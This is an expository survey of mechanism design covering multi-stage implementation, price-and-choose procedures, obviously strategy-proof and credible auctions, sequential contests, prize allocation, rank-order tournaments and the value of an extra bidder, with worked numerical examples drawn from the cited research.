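Another theoretical solution keeps fines tiny by spreading the decision over many rounds. In *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, Glazer and Perry (1996) let the players take turns reporting everyone's preferences. Each round has only a small chance of deciding the outcome. In a last round, players report only their own preferences, and these reports have a small separate effect on the outcome that makes honesty the best choice. The last player whose earlier report contradicted these final reports pays a small fine. If a lie could gain a player at most 100 in total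 and the fine is 1, the game needs more than 100 rounds, so that a lie in any one round gains less than the fine. With three or more players, this produces almost any desired outcome with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes.

But people would have to reason backwards through all those rounds. Aghion and colleagues cite an experiment on similar mechanisms by Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas. Versions with 8 and 12 stages did worse than a version with 4, even though in theory only the longer ones gave players enough incentive to be honest.

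Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, designed two-stage mechanisms in which the players report at the same time. In theory, these can carry out any rule when the players all know the facts, and they still work when there is a little doubt about the facts. Players need to believe at the start that the others are rational, but the result does not depend on what they believe after a surprising move, which is where the argument for the three-stage mechanism failed. In their experiments, one of these mechanisms led to high rates of truth-telling with and without such doubt. It also produced more honesty and efficiency than several earlier mechanisms, and people were willing to use it when they had the choice.

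### Prices instead of fines

Parties who only want to make the best joint decision don't need challenges. *Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022) describes a procedure, called price-and-choose, in which the first player sets a price for each option. Prices can be negative, but they must add up to zero. The second player then picks an option and pays its price to the first. The designer doesn't need to know either player's preferences.

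Suppose two business partners, Rosa and Sam, are choosing a site for their office, and Rosa sets the prices.

| Site | Value to Rosa | Value to Sam | Total value | Price | Rosa's payoff | Sam's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 | 10 | −4 | 6 | 4 |
| Centre | 4 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| South | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

Rosa's prices leave Sam with 4, the average of his three values, whichever site he picks. If one site were worse for Sam than the one he was going to pick, Rosa could lower its price a little and charge more for the one he was going to pick, and he would still pick it. Since Sam always gets 4, Rosa gets the total minus 4, so she wants the site with the highest total, which is the centre. Sam picks the centre in equilibrium, because otherwise Rosa could make him prefer it by cutting its price slightly.

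The player who sets the prices has an advantage. If Sam set them instead, he would get 8 and Rosa 5. Echenique and Núñez therefore let players bid for the first move. If the winner pays their bid to the other player, Rosa and Sam are each willing to bid up to 2. Rosa ends up with 7 and Sam with 6, so each gets 2 more than their average value.

The procedure also works with more players. Each player except the last sets prices for the next, and the last one chooses. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (Ogaku, 2025) applies it to insurers that share large losses. The procedure works even if there are infinitely many ways to divide the losses and the insurers disagree about how likely the losses are, as long as they know each other's assessments.

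Price-and-choose can produce the target prices of the 2018 experiment. If the seller sets a price of p for trading and −p for not trading, a buyer who values the good at 70 gets 70 − p from trading and p from not trading, so the seller can charge 35. If the buyer values the good at 20, the seller can charge 10, which is again half the value.

However, at a price of 35 the buyer can refuse to trade at no cost. If the buyer refuses, the seller has to pay the buyer 35 instead of receiving 35. The buyer might refuse out of spite, or because the seller slightly overestimated the good's value. The seller can guard against this by charging less. At a price of 30, refusing costs the buyer 10 and the seller 60. To deter a buyer who would give up 46 cents to make the seller lose a dollar, the seller would have to lower the price to about 24.

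Echenique and Núñez extend their result to players whose choices are only close to their best, with one player preparing for the worst the other might do. They also cite experiments on related procedures in which second movers tended to be hostile. But laboratory tests have supported the theory for shortlisting, where one player proposes a list of options and the other picks from it.

### A compromise without money

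Sometimes the parties cannot use money, as when two political parties negotiate a tax rate. Echenique and Núñez (2026) propose a procedure for such cases in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*. The first player offers a set of options. The second either picks one of them or counters with a set at least as large, and the first player must then pick from that set.

Suppose the tax rate can be anything from 0 to 40%. The first party wants it as low as possible, and the second wants it as high as possible. If the first party offers the range from 0 to 12%, the second can counter with 28 to 40%, and the first has to settle for 28%. If the first party offers 0 to 20%, the second can pick 20% or counter with 20 to 40%, which also leads to 20%. A larger offer would let the second party pick a higher rate straight away. The first party therefore offers 0 to 20%, and the tax rate is 20%.

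Echenique and Núñez score an outcome for each player by the share of all options that the player likes no better than that outcome. They prove that the procedure always leads to an outcome that maximizes the lower of the two scores. At a tax rate of 20%, both scores are one half. The designer doesn't need to know what the players want, but must decide which options to allow and how to measure the size of a set. If the highest allowed tax rate were 30% instead of 40%, the same two parties would end up at 15%.

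### When to use several stages

A designer should first ask what the parties would gain from a price that depends on the truth. In the 2018 experiment, chance determined the good's value, so honest announcements only moved money from buyers to sellers. With full information, only 4.1% of honest announcements of "high" were challenged, but each challenge cost the pair a trade worth 70 and two fines of 25, or 120 in total. The average loss was almost 5 per honest announcement of "high", which a fixed price would have avoided. A mechanism with several stages is worthwhile only if linking the price to quality creates more value than such mistakes destroy, for instance by giving the seller a reason to make a better product.

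The three-stage mechanism is most promising when both parties can see the relevant fact clearly and a liar would lose a lot by refusing the offer. It also helps if only one party has to announce anything, because the designer can then rule out the challenges that honest buyers fear. If quality varies by degrees or the parties may see it differently, the evidence is better for the two-stage mechanism of Chen and colleagues. Price-and-choose suits joint decisions between parties who know each other well and can pay each other.

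The designer can also make the mechanism optional and see whether people use it. If they don't, or if only one party knows the facts, it may be better to change who owns what. Aghion and colleagues show that when only the buyer learns the good's value, the parties can be led to invest almost efficiently if the seller has an outside option, for example because the seller owns a valuable asset. No contract can achieve this without such an option.

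## Making honest play easy to recognise

A seller who knows a machine's quality can challenge a buyer who lies about it. In an auction, only the bidder knows what the item is worth to them, so nobody can contradict a false report. The designer then needs rules that give players no reason to lie, and players need to recognise this.

### What the revelation principle leaves out

Suppose two bidders each have a value between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely, and know only their own. In a sealed-bid first-price auction, both bid half their value in equilibrium. The designer could instead ask them for their values and have a computer bid half of whatever they report. If the other bidder is honest, a bidder with a value of 10 who reports it honestly wins half the time and gains 5 with each win, for an average of 2.5. Reporting 8 or 12 would lower the average to 2.4. Honesty is an equilibrium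 because the computer already lowers the bid as far as the bidder would want.

The same trick works for any equilibrium of any mechanism. A player who lied to the computer would only make it play a strategy they could have chosen in the original game, and in equilibrium none of those is better than the one it plays for an honest player. A designer can therefore achieve any equilibrium outcome by asking players for their private information under rules that make honesty an equilibrium. Because of this result, called the revelation principle, theorists only have to rule out mechanisms of this kind to prove that no mechanism can achieve an outcome in equilibrium.

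However, the principle does not establish whether people will recognise that honesty is best. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, explains that this hardly mattered while economists treated mechanisms as abstract descriptions of everyday trade. It began to matter in the 1990s, when they started writing the rules of real markets, such as the clearinghouse that matches American medical students to their first jobs. A student has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by lying, and the organisers prominently advise students to be honest. Yet 17% of graduating students said in a survey that they had submitted a dishonest ranking, and 23% of recent participants did so in a paid experiment with the same algorithm.

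Players also have some reason to distrust such advice. The clearinghouse used to recommend honesty under an older algorithm for which honesty was not always the best strategy, and Google wrongly told advertisers that bidding their true value was a dominant strategy in its auctions.

### Two auctions with the same result

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. William Vickrey analysed this format in 1961, although stamp dealers had used it since at least 1893. The table shows what a bidder with a value of 10 gains from each of three bids.

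| Highest rival bid | Bid 8 | Bid 10 | Bid 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bid decides only whether the bidder wins, because the winner pays the highest rival bid. If the item is worth 10 to the bidder, bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, and the bidder then pays more than the item is worth. Bidding 8 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between 8 and 10, and the bidder then misses a chance to buy the item for less than it is worth. Bidding one's value is therefore a dominant strategy.

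In an ascending-clock auction, the price rises steadily and bidders can quit at any time but not return. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the last rival quit. If three bidders have values of 10, 9 and 6 and each quits at their value, the bidder with value 10 wins and pays 9, as in the second-price auction. Choosing when to quit is much like choosing a sealed bid, and quitting at one's value is again a dominant strategy.

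Real bidders behave very differently in the two formats. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin compared them in 1987 by giving each participant a known value for a fictitious prize. Li reports that the price was within one step of the second-highest value in 76% of the clock auctions, but in no more than 20% of the second-price auctions. Bidders in the second-price auctions were still making large mistakes after 30 rounds. The experiment was small, with only two groups playing each format, but later experiments have found the same difference.

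### Obviously best

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) proposed a definition that separates the two auctions. Honest play is obviously dominant for a player if, at every point where the player could first depart from it, the best result that can follow from departing is no better than the worst that can follow from staying honest. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if this holds for every player, whatever their values.

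In a clock auction, the honest plan passes the test at every price. For a bidder who values the item at 10, the honest plan when the price is 7 is to stay in until 10. At worst, someone else wins and the bidder gets 0, which is also what quitting now would give. Once the price reaches 10, the honest plan is to quit and get 0. A bidder who stays can win only at 10 or more, and so can get at most 0.

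In the second-price auction, a bidder makes a single decision. Suppose the bidder values the item at 10 and considers bidding 11. At best, the rivals all bid almost nothing and the bidder gains nearly 10. At worst, an honest bid of 10 loses and the bidder gains 0. Honest bidding therefore fails the test, even though it is dominant. If the rivals bid almost nothing, a bid of 10 would win at the same low price, but the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

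Li proved that the test identifies exactly those strategies that a player can recognise as dominant without such comparisons. A bidder who knows which results each bid can lead to, but not how they depend on the rivals' bids, cannot tell a second-price auction from a third-price one, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, the bidder either gets the item for no more than their bid or gets nothing. But honest bidding is not dominant in a third-price auction. If the rivals bid 11 and 5, a bidder who values the item at 10 loses by bidding honestly but wins at a price of 5 by bidding 12.

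The revelation principle does not carry over to obviously strategy-proof mechanisms. If an ascending clock auction is changed so that bidders simply report their values, it becomes a second-price auction, and honesty is no longer obviously the best strategy. A designer who wants it to be obvious has to choose the order of moves and what players see, as well as the outcome.

Obvious strategy-proofness also ensures that no group of players can lie together in a way that makes every member better off. To gain, the first member to lie would need a result better than the worst that honesty could bring, and the definition rules this out.

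When a mechanism only decides who gets something and who pays what, it can be obviously strategy-proof only if it is essentially a clock auction, though each player may have a separate clock. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission used this design to buy broadcasting rights back from television stations. Each station received an offer that could only fall, and the station could quit at any time and stay on the air. A station that valued its rights at $10 million could see that it should quit once the offer fell below that, without knowing anything about the complicated software that set the offers.

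### Li's experiment

Li tested the idea in 2015 with 144 participants at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of the second-price auction and half played ten rounds of the clock auction, for prizes worth between $10 and $130 to each bidder. Everyone then played ten rounds of a variant that none of them could have seen before. In its sealed-bid form, the highest bidder won only if their bid exceeded the second-highest by more than a random amount of up to $3, and then paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. In its clock form, the price kept rising by the random amount after the last rival quit.

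Finally, the groups played a picking game in which each player got one of four cash prizes, with the order drawn by computer. Some groups picked in turn, which makes honesty obvious because a player only has to take the largest prize left. Others submitted rankings in advance. Honesty is still dominant in that version but no longer obvious, because a player who ranks the second-largest prize first may get it, while an honest player may end up with the third-largest.

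For the auctions, the table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. For the picking game, it shows how often the outcome differed from the one under honest play.

| Game | Rounds | Sealed bids or rankings | Clock or live picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
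| Unfamiliar auction | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Picking game | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Picking game | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

These errors are large, since the winner of a standard auction would make only about $4 if everyone bid honestly. Practice and small stakes don't fully explain the difference between the formats. When 404 other participants played the picking game once, for prizes of up to $15, 40% of the games with rankings had the wrong outcome, compared with 8% of those with live picks. Players who submitted a wrong ranking lost $2.30 on average.

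Several well-known theories of mistakes cannot explain this pattern. Some assume that players misjudge what others will do, but such misjudgments should not matter when honesty is best whatever others do. Standard versions of quantal response equilibrium, which allows for random errors, seem to predict larger errors in the clock auction than in the second-price auction, the opposite of what happened.

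### What helps about the clock

Li's two auctions differ in more than obviousness, because bidders in the clock auction also consider one price at a time and watch their rivals quit. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these features in 2022 by adding intermediate formats to Li's design. In one, participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock that dropped each of them at their bid. They could not act while the clock ran, so this was still a second-price auction. In another, they bid live but could not see when rivals quit. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) reports the share of the total reduction in errors that came with each change.

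| Change | Is honesty obvious afterwards? | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Show a clock after the sealed bids | No | About half |
| Let participants bid live on the clock | Yes | 12% (not statistically significant) |
| Show when rivals quit | Yes | Almost 40% |

Honesty becomes obvious only with the change to live bidding, which contributed least to the clock's advantage. Live bidders made smaller errors in the very first rounds, perhaps because live auctions are more familiar, but the others soon caught up. So most of the advantage seems to come from what bidders see, and a designer can provide much of that without live bidding.

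Zhang suggests that a clock helps because it leads people to compare neighbouring bids. Suppose an item is worth $3.50 to a bidder, bids are in whole dollars, and nobody wins if there is a tie. The best bid is $4. To compare it with $7, the bidder has to consider rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, but to compare it with $5, they only have to consider a rival bid of $4. A bidder who keeps moving a dollar up or down whenever that is better will arrive at $4 from any starting point. A clock prompts such comparisons because it goes through the prices one step at a time. But as Zhang acknowledges, bidders may also have learned from the feedback the clock gave them.

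Obviousness is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. By Li's definition, the solution to a Sudoku is obviously dominant because it guarantees the best result, but finding it can be hard. Conversely, suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10 and receive that number plus 20 times the other's. It is easy to see that 10 is the best choice, but it fails Li's test because picking 10 may bring only 10, while picking 9 may bring 209.

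### Goals that obvious rules cannot reach

Some strategy-proof mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version. Suppose Asha, Bo and Cem want to exchange flats, and each prefers either of the other two flats to their own. In top trading cycles, each person points to the flat they like best. If their choices form a loop, the people in it trade flats and leave, and anyone left over repeats the procedure. Honesty is a dominant strategy, but Li proved that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can produce the same result with three or more people.

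The proof concerns the first person who has to reveal a preference. Suppose this is Asha, who likes Bo's flat best and Cem's second. If she says so, Bo and Cem may want each other's flats, in which case she keeps her own. If she claims to like Cem's best and Cem wants hers, she gets her second choice. Lying can therefore leave her better off than honesty, and the same problem arises if Bo or Cem goes first.

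Medical matching faces a similar obstacle. A match between applicants and hospitals is stable if no applicant and hospital would both rather have each other than the partners they got. The usual way to find one is deferred acceptance, in which applicants apply to their favourite hospital, each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, and rejected applicants apply to their next choice. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the applicants. But Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved that for general preferences no mechanism that always produces a stable match can be obviously strategy-proof for either side.

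The impossibility arises even when just three hospitals disagree in a particular way about three applicants, so it is almost unavoidable in a large market with varied preferences. But if all the hospitals rank the applicants in the same order, the applicants can take turns choosing in that order. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski extend this solution to hospitals that disagree only mildly. The extension fails once one hospital ranks three applicants in the order a, b, c and another prefers c to a.

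A designer who sells several items at once may also have to give up some welfare. According to Li, if the items are substitutes and the bidders' values are independent of each other, there is always an obviously strategy-proof mechanism that achieves at least half of the highest possible expected welfare.

### Bidding at any hour

Even where a clock auction would work in theory, all the bidders have to be present at the same time. That is feasible when the stakes are high, but not for a website that runs hundreds of thousands of small auctions a year. With sealed second-price bids, bidders don't have to be present together, but honest bidding stays dominant only if they learn nothing about earlier bids. eBay still shows all the losing bids and hides only the highest one. In *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Nagel and Saitto (2025) ask when such openness is worth losing dominance.

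Openness removes dominant strategies because rivals can react to the bids they see. Suppose a rival plans to bid 50 if anyone else has already bid and 3 otherwise. A bidder who values the item at 10 would lose by bidding early but win at a price of 3 by waiting. If the rival instead planned to bid 3 after seeing a bid and 50 otherwise, waiting would be the mistake. Few people would follow either plan, but a dominant strategy has to be a best choice against every possible plan.

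Nagel and Saitto therefore propose a weaker standard with two conditions. Each player must have a strategy that would be dominant if the others could not react to what they see. And when everyone plays such a strategy, no player must be able to gain by switching, whatever the players' values are. A player who overlooks how others might react then sees a game with a dominant strategy, and a player who considers those reactions still has no reason to deviate.

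An online second-price auction meets this standard if the platform hides whether anyone has bid a given amount until the final price is certain to reach that amount. Suppose the highest bid is 12 and the next is 5. A new bidder who values the item at 10 and could see the 12 would know they would not win, so they would not care whether they bid 10 or nothing. The winner's price would then depend on that arbitrary choice. If they see only the 5, they have a reason to bid 10. Nagel and Saitto prove that no format that meets their standard reveals more than eBay's.

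Openness can help bidders rule out bad choices and check that the platform follows its rules. In several experiments that Nagel and Saitto cite, players did better under more open rules, even though honest play was no longer a dominant strategy. But openness can also help bidders collude if they meet regularly, as in government procurement, so Nagel and Saitto recommend open formats mainly for people who interact only occasionally.

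### An auctioneer who may cheat

So far we have assumed that the auctioneer follows the rules. But in a second-price auction the auctioneer sees all the bids and can gain by lying about them. If the highest bid is $100 and the second-highest is $80, the auctioneer can claim that the second-highest was $99 and charge the winner that instead. The winner cannot detect the lie, because an honest auction could have ended the same way. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

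Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot profit from a deviation that no bidder would detect. They assume that the auctioneer wants revenue and talks to each bidder privately. They compare auctions that maximise expected revenue, assuming that only the winner pays and that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

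| Format | One sealed bid each | Honesty dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

No such auction has all three properties. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy only if the winner's price depends on the rivals' bids, and an auctioneer who already holds every bid can lie to the winner about them. A first-price auction is credible because winners pay their own bids, but bidders have to work out how far below their value to bid.

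An ascending auction protects bidders because the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, and the auctioneer has set the reserve price that maximises revenue, which is 10 if the item is worth nothing to the seller. The second-to-last bidder quits at 12. If the auctioneer pretends that this bidder is still in and lets the price rise to 13, there is a one-in-eight chance that the remaining bidder, whose value is between 12 and 20, will quit first. The auctioneer would get 7/8 × 13, or about 11.4 on average, which is less than the 12 from ending the auction honestly. *Private From Whom?* (2025) also ranks the ascending auction above the second-price auction for privacy, since it reveals no more to the bidders.

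For Akbarpour and Li, the choice of auction format depends on the setting. Some advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds, which is too fast for a clock auction. Having a dominant strategy matters most for inexperienced bidders, and credibility matters most for bidders who do not know each other or want their bids kept secret.

According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), some sealed-bid auctions have all three properties for certain distributions of values, if the auctioneer can use a public channel where everyone sees the same messages.

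Without public messages, the choice can be even narrower. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) studies a seller whose cost is private, so bidders do not know what the reserve price should be. In its example, two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller with no costs should announce a reserve of 1 and accept bids of 1 or 5/3, while a seller with a cost of 0.7 should announce a reserve of 2. But if a seller with no costs gets a bid of 5/3 from the first bidder, it can tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first bid, so it earns about 1.83 on average instead of 1.67.

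Bidders who expect this will bid less, so the seller loses. Announcing the reserve price publicly solves the problem. If that is impractical, the seller can use an ascending auction. It remains credible because a seller who finds a second bidder willing to beat the current price does best to go back to the first bidder and let the two compete.

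## Making players compete

An auction leads bidders to show what an item is worth to them by making them compete for it. Competition can also lead people to work hard when a designer cannot pay them for specified actions, because the designer cannot observe the actions or put a price on them. For example, a city that wants a good design for a bridge cannot see how hard the architects work and does not know what an hour of their thought is worth. It can still compare their designs and give a prize for the best one, and the architects' wish to beat each other then determines how hard they work.

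### The lottery contest

In a lottery contest, each player's chance of winning the prize equals their share of the total effort. A player who supplies 30% of the effort wins with probability 0.3, and all players spend their effort whether or not they win. Economists use this model for lobbying, research races and advertising. Effort can be any amount from zero upwards, so players weigh small increases, whereas a player making a draft pick or deciding whether to enter a market compares a few branches of a game tree.

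Suppose the prize is worth 1 and we measure effort by what it costs. A player who puts in x when the others put in y between them gets, on average,

x / (x + y) − x

Extra effort raises the player's chance of winning at the rate y/(x + y)² and costs 1 per unit, so the player adds effort until that rate equals 1. With two identical players, y = x, so 1/(4x) = 1. Each puts in 1/4, for a total of 1/2. With three players, y = 2x, so each puts in 2/9, for a total of 2/3. With n players, the total is (n − 1)/n, which approaches the value of the prize as n grows.

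### Showing players each other's efforts

A designer can also let the players move in turn and announce what earlier players have done, for example on a public leaderboard. Hinnosaar (2024) proved in *Optimal sequential contests* that with three or more identical players, each announcement raises total effort. The table applies the method to three players.

| Announcements | Efforts | Total effort | Payoffs |
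|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 |
| After the first player | 0.38, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.13, 0.06, 0.06 |
| After the first and second players | 0.36, 0.26, 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.10, 0.07, 0.04 |

When total effort is already high, a player who sees others work harder wants to work less, because extra effort would gain little. An early player whose effort is visible therefore has a second reason to work hard, which is to discourage later players. Later players do cut back, but by less than the early player adds. If they cut back by more, the early player could get a larger share of a smaller total effort by working harder still, and so would not yet have made their best choice.

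The figure of 0.79 comes from working backwards. If the first two players have put in S between them, the third does best to bring the total up to √S. A final total of X is therefore possible only if the first two put in X². By the same kind of argument about the second player, the first must have put in X²(2X − 1). The first player's own best choice then requires

6X² − 6X + 1 = 0

The larger solution is X = 1/2 + 1/(2√3), or about 0.789. The smaller one, 0.21, would require negative effort from the first player. Hinnosaar works with totals because the usual method computes each player's best reply to what they have seen. That method produces unmanageable formulas by the time it reaches the second player, and it has no explicit solution in longer contests.

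Hinnosaar's 2018 version of *Optimal sequential contests* points out that an announcement changes nothing when there are only two players. If the first player raises their effort slightly from 1/4, the second player's best reply stays the same, so the first player cannot gain by discouraging the second.

The effect grows quickly with the number of players. Five players who move in turn together put in more than 24 players who choose at once, and 14 who move in turn put in more than 16,000 who choose at once. In a long sequence, the first player puts in about half the value of the prize, the second about a quarter, the third about an eighth, and so on.

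Earlier players always work harder and earn more than later ones, but announcements can still leave them worse off. In the table, the first player earns more than under secrecy if only their own effort is visible, but less if the second player's effort is visible too. Every announcement makes the players worse off as a group, because it raises total effort but not the prize.

Whether a designer should announce efforts therefore depends on whether effort is useful. A research contest benefits from full openness. When firms lobby for a monopoly, their effort is wasted, so the same result favours hiding it until everyone has committed. Lobbyists in the United States must report their spending every quarter, which by this reasoning could encourage them to spend more, although disclosure has other purposes. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (Hinnosaar, 2019) finds that for designers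 with other aims, the best arrangement is often still simple: no announcements, one after the first player, or one after every player.

These results assume that players are identical, know everything about each other except hidden efforts, and each have a chance of winning proportional to their effort. The advantage of moving early can reverse under other assumptions. In *Contests with Sequential Entry and Incomplete Information*, Deng, Fu and colleagues study contests in which the highest effort always wins and players do not know each other's ability. Later players in these contests always have higher expected payoffs than earlier ones.

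Real leaderboards seem to help on balance. Hinnosaar cites work by Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall that combined field data from online prediction contests with a laboratory experiment. Public rankings encouraged some contestants and discouraged others, but the best predictions improved.

### One large prize or several equal ones

The designer has to decide how to divide the prize budget. With two contestants, a second prize is a payment for losing. If the designer splits $100 into prizes of $60 and $40, the contestants are competing for only the $20 difference. With more contestants, a second prize also motivates people who have little hope of coming first, so the best split is less obvious.

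*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) studies contests in which each contestant knows only their own ability and the highest effort wins. If each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last, the designer gets the most effort by putting all the money into one prize. If each extra unit is harder than the last, several prizes may be better, because a single large prize can push the strongest contestants to a point where extra effort is very hard for them.

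Contests such as programming competitions and academic conferences also compete for entrants. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) models this in two stages. Designers first announce their prizes, and then each contestant chooses one contest and decides how hard to work. Each contestant's cost per unit of effort is constant and depends on their skill.

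The best prizes depend on what the designer wants. For designers who care about effort, such as the total, the highest, or the sum of the top few, a single prize is best whatever rival contests offer. Designers who want as many entrants as possible above some level of skill always do best to divide the money equally among a certain number of top places.

To see why, suppose a contestant is only just skilled enough for the designer to want them. There are two other potential entrants, and the budget is $90. The table shows the contestant's expected prize, depending on how likely each of the others is to enter the same contest and beat this contestant.

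| Chance that each rival enters and wins against the contestant | One prize of $90 | Two prizes of $45 | Three prizes of $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $58 | $43 | $30 |
| 50% | $23 | $34 | $30 |
| 80% | $4 | $16 | $30 |

A designer who wants only the very best entrants should offer one prize, and a designer with a lower threshold should offer more. Unequal prizes are never better at attracting the desired entrants. With $90 to award, for instance, prizes of $60 and $30 are worth as much to a contestant as a one-in-three chance of competing for a single $90 prize and a two-in-three chance of competing for two $45 prizes. They therefore cannot be worth more than the better of those two options. But prizes that attract entrants don't necessarily make them work. If three entrants compete for three equal prizes, each gets $30 whatever they do and has no reason to make an effort.

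Deng, Li and colleagues also found that telling contestants how many others have entered does not change, on average, which contests people choose or what the designers get.

The best choice of prizes also depends on contestants' attitudes to risk. Olszewski and Siegel (2017), in *Performance-Maximizing Contests*, find that large contests with risk-averse contestants should typically offer many prizes that decline gradually with rank. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) shows that prizes should become more equal as contestants become more sensitive to losses, because people who dread an unfavourable draw may otherwise stay out.

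A single prize regains its advantage if contestants can choose how much risk to take, for instance by submitting an unproven design. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) shows that giving everything to the winner then maximises expected effort for a wide variety of costs, including those that rise ever more steeply. Earlier work had found that when costs rise this way and there is no luck, more unequal prizes reduce effort. A designer who copies a prize structure from another contest should therefore check whether the contestants there could choose their own risks.

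### Pay by rank or pay by output

Employers use contests too, for example when several vice-presidents compete to become president. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) compares such contests with paying people for what they produce. In its model, a worker's output is effort plus luck, and the worker with the higher output gets the larger of two fixed prizes.

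Suppose each unit of output is worth $10 to the firm. If the firm pays $10 per unit, workers add effort until the effort of producing another unit would outweigh the $10, and each produces, say, 150 units and earns $1,500 on average. Now suppose the firm offers $2,500 to the better of two equally able workers and $500 to the other. If one more unit raises a worker's chance of winning by half a percentage point, it raises expected pay by 0.005 times the $2,000 gap between the prizes, or $10. The incentive is the same as before, so each worker still produces 150 units and earns $1,500 on average.

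Effort depends only on the difference between the prizes, while their average determines whether people want the job. If the gap is too large, workers put in more effort than is worthwhile. They bear the burden of that effort, so a rival firm could lure them away by offering a smaller gap.

The more luck matters, the larger the gap must be. If luck mattered twice as much, so that one more unit raised the chance of winning by only a quarter of a percentage point, the gap would have to be $4,000. With an average of $1,500, the winner would get $3,500 and the loser would have to pay $500. Too little luck is also a problem, because a worker who falls slightly behind is then almost certain to lose. There may then be no equilibrium in which both workers choose a definite level of effort.

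Since both schemes work equally well for workers who do not mind risk, the firm can choose the one that is cheaper to run. Counting a salesperson's sales is easy, so firms usually pay salespeople by output. Measuring how much each executive adds to profits is very hard, but the board may be able to tell who did better. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why someone's salary may triple on the day they are promoted to president, although their skills have not tripled. The high salary motivates everyone still competing for the job.

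### One more bidder

Competition among buyers raises the price instead of effort. Suppose a company is worth nothing to its seller and between $0 and $12 million to any buyer, with every value equally likely. With one buyer, the seller's best strategy is to demand $6 million and refuse to bargain. The buyer accepts half the time, so the seller gets $3 million on average. With two buyers and an ascending auction without a reserve price, the seller gets the lower of the two values, which averages $4 million. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, proved that in general an auction without a reserve price among N + 1 bidders brings in more, on average, than any way of selling to N of them, however well the seller negotiates.

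The proof uses marginal revenue. If a seller lowers a fixed price just enough to include buyers with a value of v, the seller gains v from each of them but loses a little on every buyer who would have paid more. In the example, the net gain per added buyer, or marginal revenue, is 2v − 12. This is zero at v = 6, the best price for a single buyer. Bulow and Klemperer show that an auction's expected revenue equals the expected marginal revenue of the winner.

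With one buyer and the best price, the seller earns, on average, that buyer's marginal revenue when it is positive and zero otherwise. With two buyers and no reserve, the seller earns, on average, the higher of their two marginal revenues. The second buyer's marginal revenue averages zero, because a price of zero would sell to every buyer and bring in nothing. So when the first buyer's marginal revenue is negative, selling to the second buyer is on average at least as good as not selling. When the first buyer's marginal revenue is positive, adding the second buyer can only raise the higher of the two or leave it unchanged.

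The result needs several assumptions:

- The bidders are alike, in the sense that their values come from the same distribution.
- What one bidder knows is independent of what the others know. If their information is related, the result still holds against standard ways of selling.
- Marginal revenue rises with a bidder's value.
- The extra bidder is serious, which means that they value the item at least as much as the seller does.

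In the example, if a second bidder is serious with probability p, the auction's expected revenue is p × $4 million. The auction therefore beats the single negotiation only if p is at least 0.75.

A seller who has two bidders and knows the distribution of values can raise average revenue further, from $4 million to $5 million, by setting a reserve price of $6 million. However, the company then remains unsold a quarter of the time, which lowers welfare. Unlike finding another bidder, setting the right reserve also requires knowledge that the seller may lack.

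Company directors sometimes promise one buyer not to look for others, and Bulow and Klemperer's analysis suggests that they shouldn't. In 1993 the film company Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom, although it knew that a rival, QVC, was interested. Paramount gave Viacom options on 24 million Paramount shares and promised it a fee of $100 million if anyone else bought the company. The directors argued that shutting out other bidders had got them a better price. QVC sued in Delaware and won, a decision that Bulow and Klemperer's analysis supports.

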